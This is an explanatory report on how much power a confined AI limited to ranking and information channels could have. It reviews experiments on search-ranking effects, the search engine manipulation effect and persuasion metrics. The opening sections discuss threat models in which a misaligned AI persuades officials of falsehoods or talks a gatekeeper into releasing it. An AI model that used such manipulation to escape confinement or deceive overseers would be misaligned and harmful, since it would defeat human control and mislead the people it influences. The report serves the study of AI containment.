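# How much power an AI confined to ranking and information channels really has

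## What a confined AI could do, and how influence is measured

A confined AI, or boxed AI, is one that can affect the world only through the information it shows people. It has no robots, no money and no access to other computers. It can change things outside its own hardware only when someone reads a sentence or clicks a link and then acts.

AI safety research treats confinement mainly as a precaution that lets people use a very capable machine without letting it act on its own. The best-known version is the oracle, an AI that only answers questions. *Thinking inside the box* (2012), a paper on how to control such a system, starts from the worry that a superintelligent machine could direct the future according to flawed goals. It finds that even an oracle "presents considerable challenges". One challenge is that an oracle's answers can influence the people who receive them.

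How much protection confinement gives depends on how much power information has on its own, which is partly an empirical question. Search engines, social media feeds, advertisers, broadcasters and chatbots all influence people through what they show them. Researchers have run experiments on all of these, but nobody has run one with a superintelligence. The leading models of 2026 work as agents with tools, so they are confined only if someone restricts them.

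### Selecting, ordering and writing

An AI of this kind can influence a person in three ways. It can select which items the person sees, order those items, and write new ones.

Search engines and social media feeds are ranking channels, meaning systems that select existing content and put it in order for people. A search engine, for example, picks a few pages out of billions. An advertising system mostly selects, by deciding which of many competing ads each person sees. A censor's filter also selects, by removing content. A chatbot writes text, and the AI summary at the top of a page of search results combines selecting, ordering and writing, since the system picks the sources, decides which to lead with and composes the text.

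The order in which items appear can affect what people choose, even though it seems the weakest form of influence because everything is still there for anyone who scrolls. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) explains why. If a recommendation model predicts that a visitor will like a video, and the site therefore displays it prominently, the visitor becomes more likely to watch it, so the prediction comes true partly because the site acted on it. The paper distinguishes learning, where a platform finds out what people already want, from steering, where it pushes them towards what suits the platform. (The next section covers performative power, the paper's measure of how far a platform can steer, along with the search experiments.) Separating learning from steering takes an experiment that changes the ranking and records what people do, because a log of clicks does not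 distinguish the two.

None of the levers includes payment or force. *Persuasion*, a survey by the economists DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), has the same scope. It covers messages meant to change someone's behaviour and excludes monetary incentives and coercion. A confined AI could still promise money, but it would have to find someone who believed the promise.

### The dispute

One view is that a sufficiently intelligent system could get almost anything done through words or rankings. Some salespeople and cult leaders already strongly influence people by talking, and there is no obvious reason why the best human talker should be the limit. The opposite view is that intelligence cannot make up for a narrow channel. The system knows about its reader only what the reader reveals, it can say only as much as the reader is willing to read, and the reader can ask a friend or stop reading.

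Some arguments for the first view rely on an unstated assumption that the AI has a wider channel than a confined AI does. The essay *AI could defeat all of us combined* presents a thought experiment in which a huge and growing set of highly skilled humans on another planet tries to take down civilisation using only the internet. This is a good reason to worry about AIs without bodies, but someone with the internet can open accounts, rent servers and hire people. A confined AI can do none of this unless a person does it on its behalf.

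A more moderate form of the first view rests on weaker assumptions. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* considers AIs that try hard to convince people in government of particular falsehoods, such as that a longtime adviser is secretly undermining them. According to the essay, such an AI probably could not convince anyone that 1+1=3, and probably would not need to. This seems right, and if the dangerous requests are all plausible, the second side does not help its case much by pointing out that people cannot be talked into some things.

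The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold a version of the second view. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they argue that many of the limits on an AI's power lie outside the AI, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. They also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. The writer Scott Alexander replied that human abilities evolved on the savannah, where nothing in particular would have pushed any of them to the maximum. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that biology does not determine human ability, because people get better with training and tools, including AI tools. They add that in some tasks, unlike chess, extra computation soon stops improving performance.

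They develop that last point for forecasting, where it is fairly convincing because an election contains noise that no amount of computing removes. It is less clear what the equivalent noise would be when the task is changing someone's mind.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared an AI with professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, using real donations to charity as the outcome, and the AI did better. So AI can beat trained persuaders, at least in short text conversations. But a gift to charity is a poor test of the prediction, which was about people acting against their own interests.

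The best-known evidence on the first side comes from role-played escapes, in which a person playing the AI tried to persuade a gatekeeper (someone with the power to release it) to let it out. The report covers these late, after the measured effects.

### From exposure to action

For a message to affect what a person does, the person usually has to be exposed to it, pay attention to it, come to believe something, form an intention and then act. The effect can shrink at each step. People scroll past most of what is on their screens. Some readers already agree with the message, and others hold their views too firmly to change them. Believing that a candidate is right about one issue is only one of many things that affect how a person votes. People who fully intend to do something still forget, or find that it takes too long.

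Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, measured how many people would talk with a political chatbot and how much it changed their opinions. They bought advertisements on Meta's platforms that offered people $1 to talk with a chatbot about politics. The ad reached 8,253 users, and 73 conversations, under 1%, included at least two messages from the user. In a separate survey experiment that required participants to have the conversation, a chatbot raised support for letting undocumented immigrants pay in-state college tuition by about 13 percentage points. About 5 points of that increase remained a month or so later. Together, these results imply that showing the ad to 8,253 people would produce three or four lasting changes of opinion. That estimate is probably too high, since the paid survey participants seemed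 more willing to engage than the people who came from Meta.

Chen and colleagues also asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of a survey effect would remain in the real world for video ads that viewers cannot skip. The median answer was 14%, but answers ranged from 1% to 60%.

Most of the loss in the Meta test came at the start, in getting people to talk. A confined AI might not face that problem, because people already use search engines and popular chatbots many times a day, and a gatekeeper whose job is to read an AI's output will read it. The figures are a good guide to what a campaign can achieve with advertisements, but less so for a system with an existing audience.

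An AI can also get people to act without first changing their beliefs. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models talk with British adults for about seven minutes, then gave the adults the chance to sign a real petition. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website and submitted a name and email address. The conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The instruction that changed attitudes most, to fill the conversation with information about the issue, had the smallest effect on signing among the eight strategies in the second experiment. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who had supported the petition beforehand and so did not need to change their minds.

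The participants were paid and the acts took little effort, and Hackenburg and colleagues say that such engagement may be hard to get outside a paid survey. Still, the result is a reason not to infer one link from another, such as a change in belief from a count of clicks. *Whale You Go Green?* (2026), a paper on AI avatars and environmental habits, makes the same point in its review of earlier work, which says that the effects of conversational AI are not interchangeable across beliefs, intentions and behaviour.

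### The measures, with one example

Studies of influence report results in several units, and the same result can look small in one and large in another. Suppose researchers randomly split 2,000 people into two equal groups and send one group a message urging them to sign a petition. Only half of that group opens the message.

| | Sent the message | Not sent it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
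| Opened it | 500 | 0 |
| Signed | 440 (44%) | 400 (40%) |

**Percentage points and relative change.** Signing is 4 percentage points higher in the first group (44% versus 40%). In relative terms it is 10% higher, because 440 is 10% more than 400. The relative figure is always larger, and the gap between the two grows as the behaviour gets rarer. For example, a rise from 1% to 2% is an increase of one percentage point, but a relative increase of 100%.

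**Intention-to-treat effects.** The 4 points are an intention-to-treat effect, which is the average effect of being sent the message, whether or not people opened it. Comparing the 500 who opened the message with everybody else would lose the benefit of the random split, because people who open messages about petitions probably sign more petitions anyway. If the message can only affect people who open it, an average effect of 4 points across the whole group means an average effect of 8 points among the half who opened it.

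**Persuasion rate.** This is the share of people reached by a message who change their behaviour because of it, among those who were not going to do the thing anyway. DellaVigna and Gentzkow compute it, in percent, as

f = 100 × (y_T − y_C) / (e_T − e_C) × 1 / (1 − y_0)

y_T and y_C are the shares who act in the treatment and control groups, e_T and e_C are the shares who receive the message, and y_0 is the share who would act with no message. For the example, the formula gives 100 × (0.04 / 0.5) × (1 / 0.6), or about 13%. Counting people gives the same answer, because 500 people opened the message, 300 of them would not have signed without it, and 40 of those 300 signed.

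The persuasion rate can be much larger than the change in the outcome. DellaVigna and Gentzkow imagine a mailer that raises turnout by one percentage point, when only 10% of the target group received it and 80% would have voted regardless. The persuasion rate is then 50%. The one point measures the change in turnout across the whole group, while the 50% measures the mailer's effect on recipients who would not otherwise have voted. *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* explains that the usual formula often overstates the true causal rate, so it is safer to treat published rates as high estimates.

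**Standard deviations and Cohen's d.** Many outcomes are measured on a scale, such as how warmly someone feels towards a party from 0 to 100. The standard deviation (SD) describes how much people's answers typically vary. If the SD is 20 and a message raises the average from 50 to 52, the effect is 0.1 SD. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages, measured in SDs. If answers follow a bell curve, a rise of 0.1 SD would move a person from the middle of the group to ahead of about 54% of it.

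Standard deviations (SD) allow rough comparison between scales and yes-or-no outcomes. In the second experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, support for the petition rose by 0.15 SD and signing rose by 19.7 percentage points. A yes-or-no outcome has an SD of at most 0.5, so signing rose by at least 0.39 SD, more than support did.

**Confidence intervals.** Another 2,000 people would have given a slightly different result. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true effect in 95% of many repetitions of the study. For the petition example, it runs from about −0.3 to +8.3 percentage points. With ten times as many people and the same percentages, it would run from about 2.6 to 5.4. The tuition experiment by Chen and colleagues was large enough to give a fairly precise estimate. The chatbot's immediate effect was 0.36 points on a five-point scale, with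 an interval from roughly 0.31 to 0.42.

### Null results and missing results

The interval in the petition example includes zero, so by the usual convention the result is not statistically significant. Yet the data fit a true effect of 8 points about as well as they fit no effect. "No detectable effect" means that the study could not distinguish the effect from zero, and how much this rules out depends on the width of the interval. An interval around zero has to be narrow to be good evidence that the effect is small, because a wide one is mostly evidence that the study was too small.

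A large sample does not always make an effect detectable. DellaVigna and Gentzkow describe an advertising experiment by Lewis and Reiley (2009) on more than a million and a half Yahoo users. Only 64% of the treatment group saw the ads. The treatment group as a whole bought 3% more from the retailer than the control group, a difference that was not statistically significant. A 3% increase would matter to a retailer, but purchases vary so much from person to person that even this sample could not show whether the ads had increased sales.

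The same caution applies to one of the findings by Hackenburg and colleagues. They found no correlation between how far a version of the AI moved attitudes and how far it moved signing, but they compared only 15 versions in one experiment and 8 in the other. A standard calculation on the 15 gives an interval for the correlation from about −0.5 to +0.55, so a moderate correlation in either direction is still possible. The reversed ranking of the information strategy is better evidence that effects on attitudes and effects on actions diverge.

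Publication bias is the tendency of positive results to be published more often than null ones, which inflates the average across published studies. Suppose the message raises signing by 1 point, and many teams run the 2,000-person experiment. At that sample size, an estimate has to reach about 4.3 points to be statistically significant. If journals publish only the significant increases, every published estimate will be at least four times the true effect, even though no team did anything wrong. Averaging the published studies doesn't fix this, because the studies that would lower the average were not published.

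One partial remedy is preregistration, where researchers post their hypotheses and planned analysis before they collect data. Chen and colleagues did this, as did Hackenburg and colleagues. A journal can still reject a null result, but a public record of the study will exist.

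## Swapping the top search results: effects on clicks and purchases

Only the company that runs a search engine can change its ranking, so outsiders have difficulty testing the effects of result order. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, got around this by changing the order on the user's screen. They wrote a Chrome extension, Powermeter, and 85 people installed it. Whenever one of them searched on Google or Bing, the extension hid the page while it put the results into a randomly chosen arrangement. This took about 40 milliseconds, too short for people to notice. Between September 2023 and January 2024 the extension recorded 56,971 clicks, almost 99% of them on Google.

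The rearrangements were mild. Some swapped two of the top three ordinary results, and others hid the ads or the shopping boxes. If someone repeated a search, the extension showed the same arrangement again. The researchers discarded each person's first four days of data, in case people behaved differently just after joining a study. After this and other data cleaning, 45,625 clicks remained.

With Google's normal order, the first result got 43% of clicks. When the extension swapped it with the second result, its share fell by 19 percentage points to 24%. The paper's headline figure for this relative loss is 42%, but its detailed results put it at 44%. Moving the first result down two places reduced its share by 27 points, well over half its clicks.

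Under every arrangement, the top result got the most clicks on average. Clicks would therefore seem to confirm even a poor ranking, much like the self-fulfilling video recommendation in the previous section. But the result Google had ranked first got more clicks in the top position than the results it had ranked second or third did there, so relevance mattered as well as position.

The main weakness is the sample of 85 acquaintances and other trusted people, whom the researchers contacted personally or by email and who knew what the study was about. Tens of thousands of clicks give a good estimate of how these people behave, but are much weaker evidence about everyone else. The European Commission had found a similar loss for a two-place drop in the United Kingdom, which gives the result some support. The effect on Bing looked even larger, but that estimate rests on only about 600 searches.

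For privacy reasons, the extension did not store people's searches or the sites they visited. The experiment therefore cannot show whether people who clicked on a different page formed a different belief or found the same information elsewhere.

### Performative power

Performative power is the largest average change in people's outcomes that a platform can cause by changing its algorithm. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed it as a way to measure a platform's power without first working out what market the platform is in. For the search experiment, the formula is

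PP = max over a in A of [ (1/|Q|) × Σ_q E|z_a0(q) − z_a(q)| ]

- Q is the set of searches, |Q| is the number of searches in it, and q is one of them.
- a0 is the current arrangement of results, and A is the set of alternatives the platform could use instead.
- z_a(q) is the outcome of search q under arrangement a. Here it is 1 if the user clicks on the result that Google normally puts first, and 0 otherwise.
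- E is the expected value, which averages over the chance element in what people do.

In words, for each alternative arrangement, work out how much the outcome of each search would change, ignoring the direction of the change, and average over all searches. Performative power is the largest of these averages. (Strictly, the definition uses a supremum, which also covers cases where no single arrangement reaches the maximum.)

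Nobody can observe the same search under two arrangements at once, so an experiment cannot measure the change for each search. It can only compare averages between groups. This is enough for a lower bound, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the averages but not in the formula. Suppose that 100 searches would turn out as follows:

| What the user would do | Searches |
| --- | --- |
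| Click the result in either order | 18 |
| Click it only in the normal order | 25 |
| Click it only after the swap | 6 |
| Not click it in either order | 51 |

In 100 searches, the result gets 43 clicks in the normal order (18 + 25) and 24 after the swap (18 + 6), as in the experiment. The averages differ by 0.19 clicks per search. But the swap changed whether the searcher clicked the result in 31 of the 100 searches (25 + 6), so the average change is 0.31. The split in the table is invented, but any split that matches the two totals gives an average change of at least 0.19.

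The formula uses whichever arrangement available to the platform has the largest effect, which raises the bound further. Moving the result down two places gives at least 0.27. Deleting it would take away all 43 clicks in 100, so a platform willing to delete results has a performative power of at least 0.43 on this measure. Moving the result down two places therefore has more than 60% of the effect of deleting it.

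Any such number depends on which outcome z stands for. Here z is a click on one result, but it could be the time someone spends watching a kind of video, or a voting intention, which the next section covers. A platform might have a lot of power over clicks and very little over voting intentions.

A ranker's power also depends on the alternatives people have. In the theoretical model that Hardt and colleagues analyse, a monopoly has the most performative power, and competition between two firms that offer perfect substitutes can reduce that power to zero. If this carries over to a confined AI, the AI should have less power over someone who can easily get the same information elsewhere.

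### The Google Shopping case

Powermeter's rearrangements imitate how Google displayed its own comparison shopping service, which shows offers for a product from different sellers. In 13 European countries, Google put its service's results at the top of the page, in boxes with pictures, while rival services appeared as plain blue links that its algorithms could push down, according to the press release on the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-48/22 P* (2024). The European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for this in 2017 and gave it 90 days to stop, according to the Commission's press release *Antitrust* (2017).

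The Commission had to show that a search result's position affects how many clicks it gets. According to *Google Fined by EU Commission*, a summary from the technology law society SCL, the Commission's figures were about 35% of clicks for the top result and about 1% for the first result on page two. Top results might get more clicks because they are better, so the Commission also cited evidence that moving the first result to third place cuts its clicks by about half. Even the best-placed rival shopping service appeared, on average, only on page four, according to the news site EUbusiness, so shoppers very rarely saw one.

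Google appealed, arguing in part that the Commission's data analysis was flawed. In 2021 the General Court, the lower of the two EU courts that heard the case, upheld the fine but annulled the finding that Google had harmed competition between general search engines. The Court of Justice of the European Union dismissed Google's final appeal in September 2024. It ruled that Google's conduct was discriminatory in the circumstances of this market, not that a dominant company may never favour its own products.

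The fine punished a combination of two things, the box and the demotion, and Powermeter tested them together. The extension could hide boxes and ads but not create them, so the researchers compared normal pages with pages where it had hidden these elements. On searches where Google would normally show a shopping box, the first ordinary result lost the following share of its clicks:

| Change to the page | Clicks lost |
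| --- | --- |
| Shopping box added | 23% |
| Ads and shopping box added | 44% |
| Shopping box added, result moved down one place | 53% |
| Ads and shopping box added, result moved down one place | 66% |

The 66% figure is the most striking in the paper but also one of the least certain, because only 3.2% of the recorded events, or roughly 1,500 clicks spread over seven arrangements, were on pages with a shopping box.

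Mendler-Dünner and colleagues estimate the effect on a hypothetical rival shopping site that gets 80% of its visitors from Google, 70% of them when it is among the top two results. If the site loses 66% of those visitors when ranked first and a somewhat smaller share when ranked second, the average loss is about 53%. Google could then redirect about 30% of the site's visitors (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53). The 80% is close to the figure in the Commission's decision, but the 70% is an assumption. The calculation is mainly useful for showing that a platform's power over a website is limited by the share of the site's visitors who come through the platform.

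Users' patience is another limit. A Bing experiment in the Commission's investigation ended after one week because rearranging the results made them noticeably worse. Powermeter avoided this problem by making only small changes, so its results don't show how people would respond to a ranking that was obviously bad.

AI summaries now take up some space at the top of the page. In an experiment by Agarwal (2026), a Chrome extension removed Google's summaries for some users but not others. When a summary appeared, clicks on ordinary results fell by 39.8%, and searches that ended without any click rose by 34.5%. The study followed over 1,000 participants for two weeks in early 2026, according to the researchers' article in ProMarket. The ordinary results as a group thus lost about as large a share of their clicks as the top result lost when it dropped one place in Powermeter. People did not search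 any less often, so there is no sign that the summaries drove them to other search engines.

### From clicks to purchases

Clicking is free, so ranking might strongly affect clicks but have little effect on choices that people care about. Hotel bookings are a better test. Ursu (2016), in *The Power of Rankings*, analysed 166,036 hotel searches on the travel site Expedia from November 2012 to June 2013. Expedia listed the hotels in random order for about a third of these searches. For the rest, it used its normal ranking, which puts the hotels it considers most relevant at the top.

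When the order was random, hotels near the top still got more clicks, although they were no better than the others on average. After adjusting for price, stars and other features, a hotel in the first five places was about 6 percentage points more likely to be clicked than one in 21st place or lower. But once someone had clicked on a hotel, its position made no detectable difference to whether they booked it. The estimated difference in bookings per click between the same two groups was 0.01 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly half a point either way. About 6.7% of clicks in these searches led to a booking, so the interval rules out a large effect.

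Ranking can still affect sales. If a hotel gets twice as many clicks and each click is as likely as before to lead to a booking, it gets twice as many bookings. The result suggests that ranking affects which hotels people look at, and that they then judge those hotels on their merits.

Under Expedia's normal ranking, by contrast, hotels near the top got more clicks and also more bookings per click. The higher booking rate was probably due to Expedia putting the better hotels first, though someone who had only this data might conclude that a high position makes people like a hotel more. *Measurement and applications of position bias in a marketplace search engine* (2022) found a similar problem at a site that matches customers with professionals. When the site randomised its ranking, the effect of position was large, but much smaller than earlier estimates from non-randomised data.

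People may click near the top of a randomly ordered list because they assume the top hotels are better, or because they don't want to scroll. Ursu separated these explanations using advertisements for unnamed hotels at a discount. Each advertisement takes a fixed place in the list and pushes the next hotel down by one, without changing the order of the hotels. The hotel that moved down got fewer clicks, which suggests that effort matters. Ursu's 2018 journal version of *The Power of Rankings* estimates the effect of each place at only $1.92 on average, while some earlier studies without random rankings had put it as high as $35.

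Expedia released only searches with at least one click and included a disproportionate number that ended in a booking, so the results may not hold for everyone who saw the random list. Also, although the hotels were listed in random order, people chose which ones to click. People who scroll down to the 25th hotel and click on it may be keener to book than people who click on the first, and this could hide a real effect of position on the decision to buy.

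### When a false ranking lasts

On many sites, people's choices affect the order that later visitors see, so an early lead could grow whether or not the item deserved it. The sociologists Salganik, Dodds and Watts tested this in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). On their music website, Music Lab, 14,341 people could listen to, rate and download 48 unknown songs. Some participants saw only the song and band names, while the others also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song.

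The researchers split this second group into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts, to watch the same market develop eight times. In the first experiment, the songs appeared in random positions on a grid. In the second, they appeared in a single column with the most popular at the top.

Seeing the download counts made popular songs more popular and success harder to predict. Both effects were stronger when the site sorted the songs by popularity. Quality still had some effect, if the choices of people who saw no counts are a fair measure of it. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

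The eight worlds diverged by chance, without anyone trying to mislead the participants. In a later experiment, *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts deceived participants by inverting the popularity ranking, so that the least popular song appeared to have the most downloads. They then added new participants' real downloads to the false counts. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs recovered, so the inverted ranking as a whole did not last. The false ranking also led people to download fewer songs overall.

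As in the hotel data, the influence seems to work mostly at the first step, when people choose what to click or sample. Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, reanalysed the Music Lab data and concluded that other people's choices affected which songs a participant sampled, but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it. This helps explain how a very good song can recover from last place. It needs only a few people to try it, and demoting it will not stop everyone from doing so.

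Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The marginal majority effect*, give a more exact condition for when a false lead lasts, for choices between two options. It compares two quantities:

- d is the quality gap, measured by how much more often people choose the better option when both are equally popular.
- M is the pull of a bare majority, meaning the jump in an option's chance of being chosen when it goes from just behind to just ahead.

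Suppose people choose the worse option 45% of the time when the two are level, so that d is 10 percentage points. If M is 20 points, half of that jump lies above the level point, so the worse option's share rises to 55% once it is just ahead. More than half of the newcomers then choose it, so it stays ahead. If M is only 4 points, its share rises to 47% and the lead disappears. A false lead can last whenever M is larger than d, but the worse option first has to get ahead. With M at 20 points and d at 10, it has at least a 13% chance of ending up with a lasting majority.

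Gelastopoulos and colleagues checked this against three earlier experiments on political opinions, matters of taste and factual questions. On 28 of the 29 questions where M was larger than d, the worse option (the one people chose less often when they could not see others' choices) finished with a majority in at least one run. It did so on only 5 of the other 26 questions. Some of these majorities might have disappeared in longer runs. In the experiment on matters of taste, the researchers gave the worse option a false lead of about 110 choices to 10, and the better option still overtook it on all seven questions.

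Someone who controls a ranking can probably increase M, because sorting by popularity places an option higher on the page even if it leads by only one click. They have less control over d, so a false ranking should be easiest to sustain between options that people find about equally good, and hard to sustain when one is plainly better.

### Effects on producers

Rankings also influence the people who make the content. If a video site starts to favour long videos, its creators have a reason to make them, and viewers will then see more of them even if they ignore the recommendations. Hardt and colleagues treat this as a separate kind of performative power, with creators as the population and the features of their videos as the outcome. These features include length, type and description, which a creator might change to get a better position. In their model, creators will accept a burden up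 to the value of being on the platform, so the platform has the most power over those who depend on it most.

Experiments like Powermeter don't measure how producers adapt to a change in ranking. Powermeter's extension changed the order of results at random for 85 people, so no website had any reason to respond. If the ranking changed permanently for everyone, producers would have a reason and the time to adapt, and the total effect could be much larger than the immediate change in clicks.

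A producer that loses search traffic may have to make large cuts. Business Insider's visits from unpaid search results fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, which led the news organisation to cut 21% of its staff, according to the UCLA Anderson Review. This is an example of a publisher producing with fewer people rather than rewriting its articles to suit an algorithm. Ranking was not the only possible cause of the lost traffic, since some readers now ask chatbots questions they would once have typed into Google.

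## The search engine manipulation experiments: effects on voting intention

The hotel and music experiments suggest that a ranking mostly affects what people look at, and that they then judge it on its merits. Politicians are harder to judge this way, because voters know most candidates only through what they read and hear. In 2015, the American psychologist Robert Epstein and his colleague Ronald Robertson published *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME)*, which reported five experiments on whether the order of search results could change how people intended to vote. Epstein (2023) reprinted the paper along with its vote counts in *America's Digital Shield*, his testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee.

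### The five experiments

Participants in all five experiments went through the same steps:

1. They read a short biography of each candidate, rated the candidates, and said whom they would vote for if the election were that day.
2. They had up to 15 minutes to read about the candidates on a mock search engine called Kadoodle. It looked much like Google and offered 30 real search results, six to a page.
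3. They rated the candidates and voted again.
4. They said whether anything about the rankings had bothered them and, if so, what.

All participants could open the same 30 web pages, and only the order differed between randomly assigned groups. One group saw the pages most favourable to one candidate first and those most favourable to the opponent last. Another group saw the reverse order, and a control group saw an order that favoured neither.

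In four of the experiments, Americans answered questions about the 2010 contest between Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott to be prime minister of Australia. Epstein and Robertson chose a foreign election so that participants would have no settled views, and on average they rated their familiarity with the candidates below 2 out of 10. Three of the four took place in San Diego, with 102 people each, and the fourth was online, with 2,100 people from across the United States.

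The India experiment took place during the 2014 general election, among 2,150 people who had not yet voted. They were choosing between Rahul Gandhi, Arvind Kejriwal and Narendra Modi, and rated their existing familiarity with the candidates at about 8 out of 10. Each participant saw a ranking that favoured one of the three, and there was no control group.

### Vote manipulation power

Epstein and Robertson's main measure is vote manipulation power:

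VMP = (x′ − x) / x

Here x is the number of people who, before searching, would vote for the candidate their ranking favoured, and x′ is the number who would do so afterwards. The calculation does not include control groups.

Suppose 1,000 people see biased rankings. Before the search 500 of them favour the promoted candidate, and afterwards 695 do. VMP is 195/500, or 39%. But only a net 19.5% of the group has moved, since 195 is 19.5% of 1,000. (It is a net figure because some people may have moved the other way.)

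VMP also depends on the candidate's initial support. If only 200 people had favoured the candidate at first, the same gain of 195 would have given a VMP of 97.5%. *Watching the watchers*, Zweig's critique of the 2015 paper, points out that VMP can exceed 100%, so it cannot be a share of voters.

The paper's vote counts give both measures for all five experiments:

| Experiment | People shown a biased ranking | Favoured the promoted candidate, before → after | VMP | Net share of the group that moved | Noticed the bias |
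| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| San Diego, undisguised | 68 | 31 → 46 | 48.4% | 22% | 25% |
| San Diego, lightly disguised | 68 | 30 → 49 | 63.3% | 28% | 15% |
| San Diego, more disguised | 68 | 30 → 41 | 36.7% | 16% | 0% |
| US-wide, more disguised | 1,400 | 701 → 961 | 37.1% | 19% | 8.6% |
| India | 2,150 | 728 → 805 | 10.6% | 3.6% | 0.5% |

The researchers disguised the bias by moving one result favouring the opponent onto the first page, in fourth place or, for a stronger disguise, in third. They counted people as noticing the bias only if they said something had bothered them and then used a word such as "biased" or "slanted". The last column is therefore a minimum, as Epstein and Robertson acknowledge.

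Biased rankings had a large effect in the US-wide experiment. After the search, 70% of the people whose ranking favoured Gillard said they would vote for her, compared with 54% of the control group and 33% of those whose ranking favoured Abbott. About five minutes of searching with a biased ranking therefore shifted her support by 16 or 21 percentage points relative to a neutral one. But the participants were choosing between two candidates they did not know, in a country where they could not vote. Zweig says it is not very surprising that almost any information would influence them.

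The experiment in India is a better guide to a real election, and its effect was much smaller. Zweig estimates that the rankings shifted the voting intentions of 2 to 4% of participants, depending on the candidate. This may be slightly too low, because it compares people only with their own earlier answers, while support for each candidate fell among people whose ranking favoured someone else. Allowing for this, a ranking that favoured the candidate rather than a rival added about 5 points to support for Gandhi and Kejriwal and 7 points to support for Modi.

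### Where the 20% and 80% come from

Epstein and Robertson write in their abstract that biased rankings can shift undecided voters' preferences "by 20% or more", but the India result comes close to this only after an adjustment. In that experiment, 133 people switched to the candidate their ranking favoured and 56 switched away, for a net gain of 77. Leaving out the 56 raises VMP to 133/672, or 19.8%. Epstein and Robertson justify this by saying that a search engine company would not show biased rankings to people likely to react against them. But the company would have to identify those people in advance, whereas the researchers identified them by how they had reacted.

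The paper also reports that VMP reached 80% in some demographic groups. This figure comes from moderate Republicans in the US-wide experiment, with a 95% confidence interval from 62.5% to 97.5%. An interval that wide implies that the number of them who favoured the promoted candidate rose from only about 20 to about 36. The researchers compared many overlapping groups, and the highest of many noisy estimates is usually too high.

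In the 2015 experiments, biased search results shifted the preferences of a net 19% of voters in the US-wide experiment and under 4% in India. *The Multiple Platforms Effect*, a later paper from Epstein's group, summarises the experiments as showing that biased results can shift the preferences of "between 20% and 80% of undecided voters", but neither of those numbers is a share of voters.

### Warnings, and people who noticed

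Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017), in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, repeated the experiment with the 2015 British contest between David Cameron and Ed Miliband. They recruited 3,600 people online, most of them American, and divided them equally between three versions:

| Warning | VMP | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 39.0% | 34.2 to 43.9% |
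| Banner naming the candidate the ranking favoured | 22.1% | 18.0 to 26.2% |
| Banner, plus a label on each result showing whom it favoured | 13.8% | 10.3 to 17.3% |

If the candidates started about level, these figures correspond to net shifts of roughly 19, 11 and 7% of the group. So about a third of the effect remained when every result carried a label. Clicks rose around 16th place, where the results began to favour the other candidate, so the labels seem to have worked partly by leading people to look further down the list.

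Only alternating the results, one favouring Cameron and then one favouring Miliband, prevented the shift. Whoever controls the ranking must choose to do this, so it offers little defence against someone who wants to bias the results. Someone must also judge which side each page favours, which is easier with two candidates than with most questions people search for.

Among people who saw no warning, those who noticed the bias moved further towards the favoured candidate than those who didn't. Their VMP was 67.9%, compared with 36.8% for the others. The US-wide experiment had found a smaller gap in the same direction (45.0% and 36.3%). Epstein and Robertson suggest that people trust search rankings so much that seeing a bias confirms for them that the favoured candidate is better.

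Another possibility is that people who read more carefully are both more likely to notice the bias and more influenced by what they read. Noticing was not randomly assigned, so the experiments cannot distinguish these explanations. In the 2017 experiment, people who noticed the bias were also more likely to click on lower-ranked results, which does not fit well with blind trust in the ranking. Among people who saw the banner warning of the bias, those who showed awareness of it had a lower VMP than the rest (16.7% compared with 23.6%), although the intervals overlap. The warning reduced the shift, and it is better evidence about the effect of awareness because it was assigned at random.

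### Familiar candidates and repeated searches

In *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)*, Epstein, Newland and Tang (2025) tested whether several biased searches shift voting intentions more than one does. In May 2016, they recruited Americans who were undecided about that year's presidential election and showed them search rankings that favoured Donald Trump, Hillary Clinton or neither.

VMP was 11.5% among people who searched once. A separate group searched three times, voting again after each search, and its VMP rose from 14.3% to 20.2% and then 22.6%. Each condition had 176 people who saw biased rankings, and the researchers did not preregister their methods.

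The 11.5% is close to the India result and less than a third of the figures for foreign candidates. Participants rated their familiarity with both Trump and Clinton at about 8 out of 10. VMP also fell with familiarity within the US-wide experiment, from 38.7% among people who knew little about the Australian candidates to 19.3% among those who said they knew them well. These results suggest that prior knowledge removes half or more of the effect, even among undecided people.

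Epstein, Newland and Tang argue that their earlier experiments may have underestimated the effect, because real users could see similarly biased results dozens or hundreds of times. Repetition increased the effect in their experiment, but the third search added little. On an 11-point scale of voting preference, the average shift towards the favoured candidate was 0.40 points after one search, 0.58 after two and 0.60 after three. Multiplying the effect of one search by the number of searches in a campaign would therefore be a mistake.

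Biased search results have also shifted opinions on topics other than elections. In *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, Epstein and Li ran three experiments on such topics with 1,137 US residents. They screened out people with strong opinions, so the findings apply at most to people who have not made up their minds.

### Order effects and exposure effects

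A biased ranking could change opinions in two ways. One is an order effect, in which people give more weight to pages near the top. Two people who read the same six pages would reach different conclusions if they saw them ranked in opposite orders. The other is an exposure effect, in which people adopt the view supported by most of the pages they read, and the ranking determines which pages they read.

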